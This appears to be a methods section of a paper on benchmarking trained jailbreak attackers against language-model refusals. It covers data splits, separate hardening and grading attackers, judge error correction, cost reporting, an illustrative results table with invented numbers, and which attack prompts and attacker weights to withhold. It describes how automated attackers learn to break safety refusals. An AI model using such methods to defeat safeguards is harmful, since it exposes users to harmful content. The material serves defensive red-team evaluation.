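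Testers need to remove near-duplicate requests before splitting them into training and test sets. If versions of the same request appear in both, the attacker can score well by reusing a memorized answer. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts a successful attack prompt as new only if its bigram similarity to every earlier success, a measure of how many short sequences the texts share, is below one third, a threshold chosen by inspecting examples. Applying this rule to refusal cases is a proposal, and it would need a second check on meaning, because a request for a phishing email and a request for a message that tricks people into revealing their passwords share few words but ask for much the same thing.

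Tava divided the 520 requests in AdvBench into 286 for training, 26 for development and 208 for testing, and prepared a second test set of 172 requests from HarmBench. Before training, Tava computed a hash of each set, a short code that changes if the file changes. The run stops if a hash doesn't match. Testers can use the development cases to choose settings and decide when to stop, and leave the test cases unopened until the end.

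The same study shows why the stopping rule matters. Tava ended training after seeing that the latest results on the 26 development requests met the target, and the published results come from those same requests. Stopping when results look good tends to select a favourable fluctuation. Tava therefore describes the confidence intervals as nominal.

A test cannot measure transfer without held-out cases. *REPRO* (2026) describes a search for a single attack that works on 50 AdvBench requests, scored on the same 50. The paper calls the result "coverage" and avoids the word "universal", which is right because the prompt was fitted to a known list.

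A developer also needs separate attackers for hardening a model and for grading it. OpenAI used GPT-Red for both with GPT-5.6. Hu and colleagues warn of a similar problem with fixed lists of harmful requests, which a model may memorize without becoming safer. Under the proposed rule, the grading attacker has its own training cases, starts from a different base model and, if possible, belongs to a different team. It may train against the finished model, since that is how it adapts, but the developer sees none of its prompts until the grade is final.

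Maple and colleagues mistakenly tested a model they had used to build an attack, because the hosting service offered a compressed version of it under a slightly different name. For the next release, they plan to compare the models' saved weights instead of their names. A test with trained attackers would need the same check to keep its targets, attackers and judges separate.

### What to report

**Success against the number of training cases.** The proposed curve plots the shared attacker's success on held-out cases after training on 0, 5, 15 and 60 cases. The total number of training responses has to stay at 100,000 for every point above zero. Otherwise the curve would mix the effect of more varied cases with the effect of more feedback. The result for five cases depends heavily on which five are used, so that point needs several random draws.

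A curve that rises steeply and then levels off suggests that most requests share a few weaknesses. If it is still rising at 60 cases, an attacker trained on more cases would probably find more failures. If it falls, the attacker may have had too little training on each case, which may be why Shah and colleagues got better results from a smaller training set.

A report should give the total cost and the cost per new case separately. The total is what the test cost, and roughly what someone starting without the trained attacker would have to spend. The cost per new case is what someone who already has the attacker would spend on each additional case. Combining the two into one average per test case gives a figure that falls whenever the testers add cases, even though the attacker hasn't changed.

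The account of the attacker's training should include failed runs, tuning and any responses used to decide when to stop. Limbach and colleagues sample the target at intervals to check whether the attacker is still improving, and the figure of 92,160 excludes those responses. For the attacker's use after training, OpenAI plots the number of successful attacks against the tokens the attacker has used so far, which shows how quickly it succeeds. The resources used to train GPT-Red would need to be reported separately.

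Testers can also lose access to the model. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming access, so they tested another company's model instead. Testers who want to measure a model's refusals should arrange access with the developer first. To learn what an outsider would face, they should leave enforcement on and report how many accounts they lost.

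**Success at smaller budgets.** One set of responses can show how an attacker would have done with fewer attempts. If *k* of *m* attempts on a case succeeded, the chance that *n* of them picked at random include at least one success is

1 − C(*m* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*m*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With three successes in 100 attempts, an attacker limited to ten attempts would have had a 27% chance. Limbach and colleagues use this formula for their efficiency comparison. It suits attackers that do not learn between attempts. For a search that improves as it goes, the testers should use the actual order.

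**Cases broken by any attacker.** *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* calls this measure union coverage. In one of its experiments, the best of three versions of an attack broke 69 of 100 cases, while the three together broke 88. Some of that gain may come from making three times as many attempts, so the report should give the total number of attempts alongside the figure. The figure should also include failures found while the separate attackers were practising, because a developer has to fix them whether or not they counted towards a score.

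Union coverage matters more for trained attackers because training tends to narrow the range of attacks they try. Tava measured how much an attacker's prompts for the same request differed from one another. In three runs, this variety fell to between 61% and 63% of its original level by the end of training, while success on the first attempt rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Judged only by first-attempt success, an attacker can therefore look much stronger even though it tries fewer kinds of attack.

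Responses to the same request are correlated, so Tava resamples whole requests, each with its eight responses, 2,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Each resample uses the same requests for the trained and untrained attackers, so neither attacker gets easier requests. The interval describes only the attacker from that training run. Another run could produce a better or worse one, so the testers should train at least three attackers and report each result.

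A judge that is accurate on plain requests may fail on a trained attacker's prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one judge, but 64% and 36% under another, which reversed the order of the two models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method. Maple and colleagues checked their judge on 859 labelled responses, but none came from the two attacks they added later, so its accuracy on those two is unknown.

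Labellers should see a sample of responses to every attacker, without knowing which attacker prompted each response. The sample should include responses that the judge scored as failures, so that labellers can find successes the judge missed. The testers can then correct each attacker's success rate using the judge's error rates on responses to that attacker.

When an attacker has many attempts, even a small error rate in the judge can account for most of the reported successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attacker that never succeeds will appear to break about 63 of 100 cases when it gets 100 attempts at each. For the main results, a person should therefore confirm at least one harmful response for every case counted as broken.

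### A worked example

Suppose the testers use the budgets above on 100 held-out cases. This table shows three possible outcomes, with invented numbers for how many cases each attacker broke, after human confirmation.

| Attacker | Sharing helps | Only feedback helps | Neither helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Static attacks | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fresh search, 100 responses | 21 | 21 | 21 |
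| Fresh search, 1,100 responses | 27 | 46 | 22 |
| Separate attackers | 32 | 50 | 22 |
| Shared attacker | 55 | 24 | 20 |
| Adapted attacker | 63 | 51 | 23 |

Sharing helps, since the shared attacker breaks 55 cases and the separate attackers break 32 with the same total number of responses. Suppose 29 cases are broken only by the shared attacker and six only by the separate ones. The 95% interval for the 23-point difference is then about 12 to 34 points, so the difference is unlikely to come from chance in which cases were selected. An ordinary per-prompt test, represented by the short fresh search, would have missed at least 34 of the shared attacker's 55 cases.

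Suppose also that the curve shows the attacker succeeding on 18, 41, 52 and 55 test cases after training on 0, 5, 15 and 60 cases. More than half of the improvement comes from the first five training cases, so the developer should look for a few framings that work on many requests. Some of the gain could be general skill at writing prompts, which the shared attacker practised on a wider range of requests. Testing that attacker on an unrelated model would help to check this, because general skill should carry over better than knowledge of one model's weaknesses.

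**Only feedback helps.** The separate attackers break 50 cases and the longer fresh search breaks 46, but the shared attacker breaks only 24, hardly more than the short search. The adapted attacker, which starts from the shared attacker's weights, breaks 51, about as many as the separate attackers, so starting from those weights does not help either. In this outcome the target resembles target A, where each request needs its own attack. The developer should give per-prompt tests a larger budget and does not need to train a shared attacker.

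The example cannot rule out a small benefit from sharing. If only the adapted attacker succeeds on ten of the 100 cases and only the separate attackers succeed on another nine, the adapted attacker's success rate is one percentage point higher, with a 95% interval from 7.5 points lower to 9.5 points higher. Detecting an advantage of a few points would take many more than 100 cases.

If the shared attacker had also broken 50 cases, its lessons would clearly have carried over, but pooling them would have found no more failures than practising on each case separately. The shared attacker would still save money later because, by the break-even rule, it uses fewer responses in total once there are more than 100 new cases. For 1,000 cases, it would use 200,000 responses and the separate attackers 1.1 million.

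**Neither helps.** Even with more feedback, every attacker succeeds on about as many cases as the short fresh search, which succeeded on 21. The target may have few other failures that this kind of attacker can find, or the attackers may have failed to learn. To tell which, the testers can check whether success rose on the training cases and run the same procedure on a model known to be easier to break. If the attackers do not improve against that model either, the procedure is at fault and the result is not evidence that the target is robust.

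### What to publish

MLCommons assumes it can never take back a published result, and judges each release by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. For each hazard, Maple and colleagues considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content has a lawful use, how sophisticated attackers are likely to be, and whether they mainly lack information or materials. The table extends these rules, which were written for a benchmark of fixed prompts, to a trained attacker.

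| Material | Who should have it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result for each system | Everyone | MLCommons practice |
| Scoring guide and judge error rates | Everyone | MLCommons practice |
| Splitting rules, budgets and both cost accounts | Everyone | Proposal |
| Hashes of the case lists and attacker weights | Everyone | Proposal, based on Tava's use of hashes |
| Attack prompts, responses and human labels | Auditors only | MLCommons practice |
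| The judge's component models, instructions and thresholds | Auditors only | MLCommons practice |
| Held-out cases | Auditors only | Proposal |
| Attacker weights, training code and logs | Auditors only | Proposal |

Published hashes would let an auditor confirm that the archived attacker is the one that produced the score. The auditor could then rerun it on a sample of cases and relabel some of the responses. MLCommons keeps its full records for this kind of review, and one of its member organizations has already examined the attack implementations.

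Results for a single system on a single type of harm need more care, because an attacker could use them to choose a target. MLCommons withholds them for now, since its judge makes too many errors and 24 requests per category are too few for reliable margins of error. Even after fixing those problems, it expects to keep results on indiscriminate weapons pooled across systems. But experts advised that results for each system on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons plans to publish them once they are accurate enough. The curve of success against training cases should be handled the same way, because publishing it by system and category would show which model is easiest to attack on a given topic and how few training cases that takes.

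Limbach and colleagues chose a more open policy. They release their code and trained attackers without access restrictions, but do not release the generated prompts as a dataset, because anyone could use those without skill or computing power. They argue that the method is simple, adds little to the risk from existing jailbreaks and makes academic tests more reliable. This argument is reasonable for attackers trained on small research models whose refusals people can already remove, but much weaker for an attacker that works on a capable system in public use.

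Testers should give the tested system's developer the findings first, with time to act on them. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice of its tests. Fixing a weakness that a trained attacker exploits on many requests may take longer, and developers of open-weight models cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.
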